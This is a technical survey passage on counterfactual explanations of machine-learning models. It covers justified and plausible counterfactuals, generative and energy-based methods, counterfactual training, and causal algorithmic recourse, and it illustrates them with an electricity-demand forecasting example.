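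A smaller difference is how close each must be to the original input. In Freiesleben's definitions, a counterfactual must be as close as possible, while an adversarial example need only lie within a distance that suits the attacker. A more distant input may include changes that don't affect the prediction. If a rejected woman's "counterfactual" also changed her gender to male, she would conclude that her gender had mattered, even if the model ignored it.

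The example of a perfect classifier separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples only if error is already part of the definition of an adversarial example. Browne and Swift's formal definition doesn't include it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) explicitly rejects Freiesleben's criterion and separates the two by the size of the change, which lets it reuse slightly perturbed counterfactuals as adversarial examples during training. Freiesleben's criterion is still useful because a person can check whether the model's answer for the changed input is correct. But this requires knowing the correct answer, and a meaningless image may not have one.

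Freiesleben also explains why searches on images so often end in errors. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to fall between classes, where the network had no training examples. Tabular data has fewer features, with simpler relations between them, so a small change is more likely to produce another realistic case.

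Under Freiesleben's criterion, the January counterfactual is not an attack. Demand is heading for about 29 GW, so the alarm should be off, and changing the temperature to 35.3 °C turns it off. The error is in the original input, where the lost decimal point changed the model's answer but not the true demand. That input would be an accidental adversarial example if the lost decimal point hadn't changed the temperature so much.

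### Justified counterfactuals

A counterfactual can be checked against the training data without knowing its correct label. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, warn about small regions of input space where a model predicts a class even though the region contains no training examples of that class. A search for the nearest input that changes the prediction can easily end in such a region.

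A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example without crossing a class boundary. The model must classify that example correctly and give the counterfactual the same class. This differs from training-data attribution because the example need not have caused the prediction.

A program can't check every point on a continuous path. Laugel and colleagues therefore use a chain of points, all in the same class, each less than a small distance ε from the next. Their local risk assessment uses such chains to look for pockets around an input x:

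1. Find the nearest training example that belongs to another class and that the model classifies correctly. Call it a₀.
2. Draw many random points from the ball around x that just reaches a₀, and run the model on each.
3. Keep the points that the model puts in the same class as a₀, and link any two that are less than ε apart. The program sets ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbor.
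4. Count every point with a chain to a₀ as justified.
5. For the remaining groups, sample the shell out to the next nearest correctly classified example of that class, and look for chains again. Continue until every group either connects to an example or stops growing.

Points in the groups that never connect are unjustified. Laugel and colleagues ran this procedure on the test cases of four datasets. The random forests had 200 trees, and the support vector classifier could draw curved boundaries.

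| Dataset | Classifier | Cases with unjustified points nearby | Average share of nearby points that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | Random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices | Random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices | Support vector | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism | Random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The two Boston rows show that the risk depends on the model as well as the data. Some models, such as logistic regression, have no risk because each class lies on one side of a straight boundary, so all the points in a class are connected.

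A counterfactual search won't necessarily end in a pocket of unjustified points just because one is nearby. Laugel and colleagues ran three counterfactual methods on the cases in which more than a quarter of the nearby points were unjustified. On the recidivism data, at least 94% of the results from each method were justified. The lowest figure was 63%, for Growing Spheres and one other method on the iris data. In a companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), they deliberately gave a support vector classifier an unsuitable setting, and 17.8% of its counterfactuals were unconnected to the data.

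A justified counterfactual can still be absurd. In the demand formula, a straight line between any two inputs that keep the alarm off passes only through inputs that also keep it off. The counterfactual of 35.3 °C is therefore connected to every ordinary January day in the records, which makes it justified, even though no January day is that hot.

### The path test in deep networks

All of these tests used small tabular datasets and no deep networks. Laugel and colleagues left high-dimensional data to future work, and mentioned that adversarial examples seemed to pass the test in their ongoing experiments.

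In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested whether two images given the same label by a network could be connected by a path of images that also got that label. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. If the straight line between two images left the class, their program moved its midpoint back into the class and tried again on each half. They examined 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example, and 1,000 in which one was random noise altered to get the label. They found a path every time. Unlike Laugel and colleagues, they didn't require the path to end at a correctly classified training image, but their result also suggests that an adversarial example would usually count as justified.

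*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar results from a smaller experiment, in which 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified images of ships stayed within the "ship" class, and paths made of several lines connected all the ships. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) proves that every class forms one connected region if no layer is wider than the one before and the weights and the function σ meet certain conditions. The popular max(0, ·) function doesn't meet those conditions, because its outputs are never negative.

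Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes in decision regions, the sets of inputs that a network gives the same label. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface of intermediate images that all kept the label. A hole inside the loop would make this impossible. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 in each of six ImageNet networks, including modern transformers. Their program checked labels only at sampled points, so it could have missed tiny pockets with other labels. They didn't study counterfactuals, and their intermediate images didn't have to look like real photographs.

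If each class in a deep image classifier is one connected region, every counterfactual counts as justified under the path test, including one made of invisible noise. The test would then be least useful for the networks in which adversarial examples are easiest to find. A stricter test would have to measure how likely the points along the path are. The same concern motivates the methods that use generative models or altered training to keep counterfactuals realistic.

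### What a small change can expose

A valid counterfactual is always true of the model, even if it is an adversarial example, but it may reveal very little about the model's output for other inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a version of this for continuous models. Without assurance that the output stays the same for similar inputs, a user who learns a counterfactual can predict the model's output in new cases no better than with the original prediction alone. This is because a continuous function can pass through two known values and take almost any value elsewhere. For example, someone who knows only that 35.3 °C gives 33 GW can't rule out a forecast of 40 GW at 34 °C.

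The small change may therefore reveal an artifact of how the network filled a gap between training examples, rather than a reason it drew from the data. Whether this is usually so depends on why adversarial examples exist, which researchers dispute. Freiesleben reviews the main theories. Szegedy and colleagues argued that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions that neither training nor testing covers. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear behavior of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up, as in the formula for δ.

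Ilyas and colleagues gave a very different account in 2019. They showed that adversarial examples can arise from features that people don't notice but that predict the label in both the training data and new images. On this account, noise that flips a label can look meaningless but follow a predictive pattern. An imperceptible counterfactual could come from either source, and the changed image alone doesn't show which.

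## Methods that keep counterfactuals close to real data

The January counterfactual of 35.3 °C is valid, close to the original and justified, but it is implausible because no January day is that hot. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of inputs x in the target class y⁺.

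A counterfactual should resemble real examples of its target class, as well as the data overall. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, imagine a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms raises the valuation above £500,000, and the changed house still looks fairly ordinary, but its floor area is too small for it to look like a house worth that much.

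*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) treats plausibility as a constraint. The method looks for the input nearest to the original among those that give the desired output and have a probability density p(x) above some threshold. In the demand example, the result depends on which variables p covers. The formula has no month, and over a whole year 35.3 °C with a demand of 30 GW is just a hot day with rather low demand. Suppose the engineer adds the month and holds it at January, when temperatures average 5 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If the threshold admits anything within two standard deviations, the search moves from the original 40 °C to 13 °C, where the forecast is 25.8 GW. That temperature is possible in January, but the true reading was 4.0 °C.

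Nobody knows p for real data, so each method needs a substitute for it.

### Prototypes and paths

One substitute is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. It rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a search can use the rebuilding error as a penalty. Van Looveren and Klaise show that this penalty isn't enough. Starting from a handwritten 5, such a search returned an image that was classified as a 3 but still looked like a 5. The rebuilding error was low because the autoencoder had learned what digits look like in general.

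They therefore add a penalty for distance from a prototype of the target class. Their program uses the model to label a sample of training data, then encodes the examples. For each class, it forms a prototype by averaging the encodings of the few examples nearest to the original input. It then picks the nearest prototype from another class and pulls the counterfactual's encoding toward it. Because the labels come from the model, a prototype can include examples that the model has misclassified.

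Van Looveren and Klaise measured the effect by training one autoencoder on the target class alone and another on the original class alone, then dividing the first one's reconstruction error by the second's. A lower ratio means the counterfactual looks more like its new class. They made 1,500 counterfactuals with each version of the search, three for each of 500 handwritten digits. The average ratio was 1.56 with no plausibility term, 1.36 with the autoencoder penalty and 1.16 with the prototype penalty. The prototype penalty also cut the search time from 13 seconds to 3. On measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumors, it changed more features than the plain search, but it tended to change related ones together, such as the mean radius and the largest radius.

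A plausible counterfactual may still be hard to reach from the original input. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary, which he may not be able to do without first gaining skills. Its method looks for a path from the original input to the counterfactual through common cases. This is stricter than Laugel and colleagues' test for unjustified counterfactuals, which ignores how common the points on a path are.

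FACE uses only real examples as counterfactuals. It connects every pair of examples less than ε apart and weights each connection by its length times −log(p), where p is the estimated density at the midpoint. The weight per unit of length is 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01, so a route through common cases can be more than six times as long as one through rare cases and still have a lower total weight. The user can delete connections that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger. FACE then finds the route with the lowest total weight to an example that has the desired label, enough confidence from the model and a high enough density.

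Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial dataset and on two images of a handwritten 0, where the route to an 8 passed through a series of other zeros. FACE would fail on the January input once the records include the month, because no other January day is near 40 °C. The input would then have no connections, and FACE would return nothing until someone raised ε.

### Searching a compressed space

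A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder trained so that nearby codes also produce realistic inputs. A program can therefore change the code instead of the input, then use the decoder (the half that rebuilds inputs from codes) to produce a counterfactual. In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) introduce C-CHVAE, which encodes the input, makes a small random change to the code, decodes it and checks whether the classifier's answer has changed. Features that a person can't alter stay fixed, and the autoencoder's estimate of what is typical depends on them. They call the resulting counterfactuals "faithful", meaning close to the data, whereas later papers use the word for closeness to the model. They also found that their counterfactuals were harder to attain, measured by how many percentiles each feature had to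 move.

REVISE, the method of Joshi and colleagues, follows the gradient instead. It minimizes

loss(f(G(z)), desired output) + λ × distance(x, G(z))

where z is the code, G is the decoder and f is the classifier. In one test it had to say what would keep a credit-card client from defaulting. It changed the client's highest bill of the past six months to 1,549 and the most recent bill to 2,060, which is impossible because the most recent bill is one of the six. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction themselves. The decoder had learned roughly how the two amounts vary together, but not the rule that connects them.

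### Diffusion models

For images, diffusion models have largely replaced autoencoders. They learn to remove noise from pictures, and can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how two methods, DiME and DVCE, adapt this process to produce counterfactuals. Both methods add only half of the noise to the original picture, so that its rough layout survives, and then use the classifier's gradient to push each denoising step toward the target class. Because the classifier was not trained on noisy images, they first estimate the clean picture and compute the gradient from that.

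Gradients from ordinary classifiers are often too noisy to produce meaningful changes. DVCE therefore uses gradients from a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, and keeps them within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier being explained. Another method, ACE, starts with an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the change more meaningful, according to the overview in *FiRe* (2026). With both methods, some of what the viewer sees doesn't come from the classifier being explained.

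### LeapFactual step by step

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix another weakness. A search that stops as soon as the label changes ends just past the classifier's learned boundary, which may not be the true boundary between the classes. An image that the classifier now labels "6" may lack features of a real 6.

LeapFactual uses flow matching, which trains a network to carry points from one distribution to another. Let z₁ be the code of a training image and z₀ a random code. The program picks a time t between 0 and 1, takes a point close to (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁, and trains the network to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ given that point, t and the classifier's label for the image. Following the predicted directions forward turns a random code into one typical of the label, while following them backward removes what the label determines and keeps the rest, such as the style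 of the handwriting.

To explain a prediction, the program does the following:

1. Encode the image and run the classifier to get its current label.
2. Move the code backward along the flow for the current label ("lifting").
3. Move it forward along the flow for the target label ("landing").
4. Decode the result, run the classifier again, and repeat from step 2 with the new label. Each step covers only a fraction of the full distance, so features of the two classes blend gradually.
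5. If desired, continue after the label has changed, with landing steps slightly larger than the lifting steps. This adds more features of the target class and moves the image away from the learned boundary. Cao and colleagues call the results "reliable" counterfactuals.

The procedure needs only labels from the classifier, so it also works when gradients don't exist. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, in place of a human judge to label generated portraits as smiling or not. Five rounds of blending produced the desired label for 71% of 1,024 portraits, and twenty rounds did so for 99%.

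In a test on handwritten digits, using a classifier with 96.6% accuracy, LeapFactual reached the target label in 98.7% of cases. A generator trained on the classifier's labels reached it in 94.2%, and a gradient search through an autoencoder's codes in 82.8%. LeapFactual also changed the area of the digits less, by 17% on average compared with about 25% for the other two. The optional fifth step raised its success rate to 99.1% but also raised the change in area to 23%.

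In their most revealing experiment, Cao and colleagues used photographs of galaxies in ten classes. A classifier trained on all the training images had an accuracy of 85.3%, and a weak classifier trained on a fifth of them had an accuracy of 81.1%. They made counterfactuals for the weak classifier, labeled them with their target classes and added them to its training data. Adding all the ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy to 79.7%, while adding all the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. Reliable counterfactuals therefore contain useful information about galaxies. But they probably improved the weak classifier by showing features it had not yet learned to use, which is a problem if they are meant to explain that classifier's predictions.

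### When the realism comes from the generator

Suppose a classifier meant to detect tumors instead responds to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Most of that hospital's patients have tumors, so a generator trained on the images learns that the mark and tumors often appear together. When the generator adds the mark to change the classifier's prediction, it also draws a tumor. A doctor who sees the counterfactual would conclude that the classifier looks for tumors.

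Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into an image that a classifier would label as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original, a method that reduces the model's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so validity did little to distinguish them. The REVISE image isn't necessarily the best guide to what the classifier has learned, because it also depends on REVISE's autoencoder.

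A validity check can detect an untrained classifier. Väth and colleagues included a network with random weights among the seven classifiers they tested, and none of its counterfactuals received the target label. But a classifier that has learned the wrong thing would still pass this check.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) avoid generative methods because, they argue, these explain one black box with another. To change a scan's label from "healthy" to "diseased", they find the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased and identify a small set of its pixels that is enough for that label. They then shift a patch of the healthy scan toward those pixel values until the label changes. The result need not look like disease, but someone auditing the classifier needs to know if a medically meaningless patch can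 change the diagnosis.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) keeps counterfactuals realistic and also checks whether each one changes the label given by a retrained model. This helps filter out noise that changes the label only for one set of weights. The check would also count against a counterfactual that correctly exposed a quirk of the original model.

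### Faithfulness first

Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness in the same way as plausibility, but replace the true distribution with p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution that the model with parameters θ has learned for the target class y⁺. To estimate this distribution, they treat the classifier as an energy-based model, in which typical inputs have low energy. An input's energy is minus the classifier's raw score for the target class. They generate samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly stepping toward lower energy, with some noise added. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the class.

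Their method, ECCCo, minimizes

classification loss + λ₁ (distance) + λ₂ (energy) + λ₃ (uncertainty)

The energy term pulls the counterfactual toward inputs that are typical under the model. The last term uses conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to determine which labels remain plausible for an input. The term penalizes inputs with more than one such label. The approach does not use a second network.

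Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including one of Californian house prices. On that dataset, they compared an ensemble of ordinary neural networks with an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them.

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
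| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

REVISE's counterfactuals look equally realistic for both models, so their realism can't be used to tell which model has learned realistic patterns. ECCCo's counterfactuals are far less plausible for the ordinary networks, as they should be if the method is meant to distinguish good models from bad ones.

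However, the measure of faithfulness favors ECCCo, which minimizes the same energy that produces the comparison samples. The model's predictions also don't determine the energy. Adding the same amount to the scores of all classes, and letting that amount vary from input to input, changes the energies but leaves every predicted probability the same. Two networks that predict the same probabilities for every input could therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals.

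### Training the model to have plausible counterfactuals

If a model's faithful counterfactuals are implausible, one can change the model. *Counterfactual Training* does this by generating counterfactuals during training and minimizing

classification loss + λ₁ [E(x⁺) − E(x′)] + λ₂ (adversarial loss) + λ₃ [E(x⁺)² + E(x′)²]

where E is the energy for the target class, x⁺ is a real example of that class and x′ is a finished counterfactual. The second term lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of counterfactuals, until the model no longer finds unrealistic inputs typical. The third term uses counterfactuals from an early stage of the search, when no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the model to keep giving them the original label. The last term stops the energies from growing out of control.

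The experiments covered four artificial datasets, four tables of real data about income, housing and credit, and handwritten digits. The baseline was the same kind of network trained conventionally, and ECCCo (without its uncertainty term) generated the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals' average distance from real examples fell by 59% on one artificial dataset, 10 or 11% on the housing data and both credit datasets, and 6% on the digits. It didn't change significantly on the income data or on an artificial dataset with overlapping classes. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, showed larger gains on most datasets but was too noisy to use on the digits.

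Counterfactual training also made the models much more resistant to adversarial attacks. On some datasets, strong attacks reduced the conventional network's accuracy to almost zero but reduced accuracy far less after counterfactual training. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on one credit dataset, where it fell substantially. *Counterfactual Training* suggests that the conventional network's higher score there came from meaningless associations in the data. Valid counterfactuals also became harder to find. On the income data, the search succeeded in 68% of cases instead of 99%.

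Using REVISE to generate the counterfactuals during training gave smaller and less consistent gains. This fits the worry about generators, because a counterfactual that the autoencoder has already made realistic gives the model less to unlearn. The method also requires separate target classes, so it doesn't apply directly to forecasting models that output a number.

### When the generator has seen few examples

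Joshi and colleagues train their generator on the same examples as the classifier, and DiME and DVCE also assume a generator trained on the classifier's images. Cases that are rare in the classifier's training data are therefore usually rare in the generator's too. For example, ten years of demand records contain 310 January days. If each has an independent 1-in-300 chance of being a certain kind of day, there is a 36% chance that the records contain no days of that kind. A generator fitted to such records may assign that kind of day zero probability and steer the counterfactual toward a more common kind.

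Kelly and colleagues warn that large, well-annotated datasets are often scarce in medicine, and Cao and colleagues leave imbalanced data to future work. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models, tests the generator directly. If the generator's uncertainty is right, a tenth of held-out observations should fall in the lowest tenth of its predicted range, and so on. The largest gap between the expected and actual shares was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is perfect. The generator was miscalibrated on the kinds of data where the explanations had scored best on faithfulness. But this test needs held-out examples, and there may be hardly any for rare cases.

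A plausible counterfactual can therefore show what the model outputs at a point that resembles the generator's training data. For the January forecast, it can show that the model would predict 25.8 GW at 13 °C and that the records contain similar days. It can't show that days missing from the records don't happen, or that the records are correct. If the logger had dropped the decimal point on enough earlier January days, the generator would have learned that January temperatures can reach 40 °C, and 35.3 °C might have counted as plausible.

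## Causal explanations of the model and of the world

The searches described so far treat an input as a row of numbers that can be changed one at a time. That fairly describes what a program receives, but in the world a milder day would also have changed how much electricity people used. A counterfactual that raises the temperature and leaves demand unchanged may therefore not describe what a milder day would have been like.

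### Two causal systems

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the model from the world by giving each feature two variables, the true feature, such as the outdoor temperature, and the number that the program receives. The two are usually equal. The true features may cause one another, and they may cause or result from the event that the model predicts. The inputs cause only the model's output, through computation. Setting an input doesn't change the true feature, so answering questions about the model requires no knowledge of causes in the world.

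In these terms, the lost decimal point was an accidental intervention on an input. It set the temperature reading to 40 but left the demand reading at the level the real cold had produced. Suppose instead the logger had worked. The program receives T = 4 and D = 30 and forecasts 29.4 GW, and an engineer asks what it would have forecast at 9 °C.

### A causal counterfactual in three steps

The equations of a structural causal model are assignments, one for each variable. For January days, two are enough here:

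T := u_T

D := 24 + 0.5(15 − T) + u

The term u_T stands for the unobserved influences that set the weather, and u stands for all other unobserved influences on today's demand, such as a factory closing for repairs. Over many days, u averages zero. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which here is T → D. (Causal models of time series also include earlier values among the causes.) An intervention replaces the assignment for one variable with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting T to 9 therefore changes D, but setting D to 28 doesn't change the temperature.

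A counterfactual about one particular day also has to preserve what was unusual about that day. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the unobserved influences. At 4 °C the assignment gives D = 29.5 + u, and the record shows 30, so u = 0.5.
2. Intervene. Replace the assignment for T with T := 9.
3. Recompute. Demand becomes 24 + 3 + 0.5 = 27.5 GW, and the forecast becomes 10 + 13.75 + 2.4 = 26.15 GW.

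If D stays at 30, the forecast at 9 °C is 27.4 GW. Both numbers are correct answers to different questions. The program would output 27.4 if someone typed 9 in place of 4, and one run confirms it. If the weather that day had been milder, the program would have forecast 26.15, but that number depends on the assignment for D, which isn't part of the program. Neither number is the demand that would actually have followed. Calculating that demand would require another assignment, for tomorrow's demand, which the forecasting formula only estimates.

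The answer changes again if we skip the first step and set u to its average of zero. Demand at 9 °C is then 27 GW and the forecast is 25.9 GW. These figures describe January days in general under an intervention that sets the temperature to 9 °C, not the particular day when demand was half a gigawatt higher than expected for the temperature.

The first step also assumes that the records are correct. If the engineer had started from the faulty reading of 40, the same calculation would have given u = 18.5, a demand of 45.5 GW at 9 °C and a forecast of 35.15 GW. The error persists when the temperature changes because it is included in u. The simpler counterfactual, with D fixed at 30, still gives 27.4 GW because it doesn't use the faulty reading.

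### Why the nearest counterfactual can be bad advice

The difference between the two systems matters most for recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a different decision in future. Karimi and colleagues imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender's model approves a loan if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

and this applicant reaches only $200,000. Changing one feature at a time, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in this world save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant reaches the threshold with $85,000 and $28,000. The advice to earn $25,000 more asks for two and a half times as much as necessary.

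The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. If we divide each change by the range of its feature, reaching that balance takes the applicant about twice as much effort as the $10,000 raise. But the raise changes both features, so it leads to a point farther from the original input, and a search that minimizes distance between inputs will miss it. Karimi and colleagues instead minimize the effort of the intervention, and use the structural causal model to compute the person's resulting features.

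Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by 0.8, the gap grows by only 0.2 per unit, and the applicant needs 2.5 more. If spending rises as fast as income, no raise is enough to qualify.

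Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, making the changes listed in a counterfactual explanation produces the input it describes only if none of the changed features affects any other feature. Someone could hold the affected features fixed, but that is a further intervention, which takes more effort and may be impossible. They also distinguish features that people can change directly from features, such as a credit score, that change only in response to others, such as salary and savings. Some actions add to a feature without cutting it off from its causes. An applicant who borrows from family to raise a bank balance can keep saving from each salary, so the recomputation should preserve the effect of salary on the balance.

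On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared conventional advice, based on the nearest counterfactual, with causal advice for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. The conventional advice required on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. Under the conventional advice, he would wait until he was 38. Under the causal advice, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. However, Karimi and colleagues calculated these differences rather than observing them. They assumed a causal graph, fitted the assignments to the data by linear regression, and treated the result as the truth when they worked out what each action would do.

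### When the causal model is unknown or wrong

An engineer can be confident that temperature (T) affects demand (D) and not the other way round, but records of T and D alone would not establish this. If all the variation is normally distributed, a model in which D determines T fits the same records equally well. In that model, setting T to 9 leaves D at 30, so the causal counterfactual is 27.4 GW instead of 26.15 GW. Common sense is less help with demand and price, because each affects the other.

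A hidden common cause creates a similar problem. Suppose that cold January days also tend to be dark, and that lighting accounts for 0.2 of the slope of 0.5. The fitted line would be the same as before, but warming the day to 9 °C doesn't make it brighter, so demand falls by 1.5 GW rather than 2.5, and the forecast is 26.65 GW.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several causal graphs fit the data. In its example of a mortgage applicant, the data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes slightly more effort. Sometimes no action works under every graph. For example, if the applicant can change only one feature and the model depends on another, every action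 fails under a graph whose arrow runs from the second feature to the first.

Two search methods were tested on simulated people whose features had known causes. The strict method returns an action only if it works under every candidate graph, while the relaxed method requires it to work under at least 80% of them. In the largest test, 20 features formed a chain compatible with 20 graphs, and the methods had 128 observations to fit the assignments.

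| Method | People offered an action (of 1,000) | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 341 | 251 |
| Relaxed | 436 | 184 |

All 436 of the relaxed method's actions passed when rechecked against the fitted models. More than half still failed, because the rule accepted an action even if it failed under four of the graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. The strict method can fail too, because even the right graph gives wrong predictions if its assignments are badly estimated. It can also leave most people without advice. In a loan simulation with four candidate graphs, it found an action for 93.7% of applicants when they could raise their savings directly, but for only 20.0% when they couldn't. Adding four more graphs cut the 20.0% to 1.9%.

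Even the right graph and unlimited data would not be enough to guarantee recourse. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if the changed features affect others, recourse cannot in general be guaranteed without the true structural equations. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a feature W that equals X + U, where X is 0 or 1 and U varies symmetrically around zero. In a rival model, W equals X + U when X is 0 and X − U when X is 1. Flipping the sign of a symmetric variable doesn't change its distribution, so both models predict the same distributions for every observation and every experiment. But suppose a person with X = 0 and W = 0.5 needs W to reach 1. Setting X to 1 gives W = 1.5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Telling the models apart would require observing the same person, at the same moment,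 with both values of X, which no experiment can do.

The demand example has the same gap. If u changed sign between 4 and 9 °C, demand would be 26.5 GW and the forecast would be 25.65 GW. Only background knowledge rules out such a change, even if it seems far-fetched for electricity.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two ways of handling this. The first assumes that unobserved influences have additive effects, considers many possible curves for each assignment, and recommends an action only if the expected score exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. The second drops that assumption and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, which is less specific to the person asking. Both methods assume that the causal graph is known. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes access to the whole structural causal model and leaves uncertainty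 about the graph to future work.

Another problem with advice about the future is that u may change. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1 and has not attended office hours, which add 1 point. A counterfactual that adds office hours and keeps everything else fixed puts the student exactly at the pass mark. But sleep and stress will be different at the second attempt, and a calculation that redraws them gives a one-half chance of passing. For the same reason, 26.15 GW is an answer about that January day, not a forecast for the next day at 9 °C.

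### Averaging over the features left out

Questions about the model avoid these difficulties, as long as the method intervenes on the inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Shapley scores are computed by adding features one at a time, so the method needs an expected output while some features are still missing. It can condition, averaging over cases in which the known features happened to have their present values. Or it can intervene, setting the known features to those values and drawing the missing ones as they occur in all the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two agree only when the features are independent.

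Janzing and colleagues argue for intervening, using the example of a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditioning credits each input with 0.25, because learning the second input reveals the first, whereas intervening credits all 0.5 to the first. Conditioning would similarly credit a second thermometer that the demand formula never uses, if its readings usually agreed with the first's, and an engineer looking for the source of a bad forecast might waste time checking it.

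Lundberg and Lee had defined their scores by conditioning, but their software mostly averaged without conditioning, as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to improve it by conditioning more exactly made it worse. They tested this on linear functions of simulated data and of smartphone sensor data, and the scores computed by intervening came closer to the correct ones. The example of the ignored input supports their view better than this test does, because they took a feature's correct score to be its weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly what intervening computes for a linear function.

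*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds drawbacks to both conditioning and intervening. Conditioning requires another model of how the features are related, and some researchers want it to credit features that affect predictions only through other features. A lender's model might not use an applicant's race directly but still track it closely through the postcode, and an auditor would want to know. Intervening creates inputs unlike the training data. For the faulty January forecast, it would combine a temperature of 40 with the demand of ordinary winter days. The formula extends smoothly to such pairs, but a deep network's outputs for them may reveal little about how it behaves on real days.

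*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, in which setting a feature also changes the features it affects. Temperature's attribution then includes its influence through demand, but the method needs a causal graph, and any doubts about the graph also apply to the attributions.

### Average effects of inputs and of concepts

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, measure the effect of an input over its whole range. The average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to the value α is

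E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

where y is the output, "do" marks an intervention and E is the average over the other inputs. As *Contrastive ACE* (2021) explains, the baseline is the average output when the same input varies evenly over a fixed interval. For temperatures from 0 to 40 °C in the demand formula, the effect is +0.8 GW at 4 °C, −3.6 GW at 18 °C and +7.2 GW at 40 °C. An engineer who plots these values sees the V shape, which no single score could convey.

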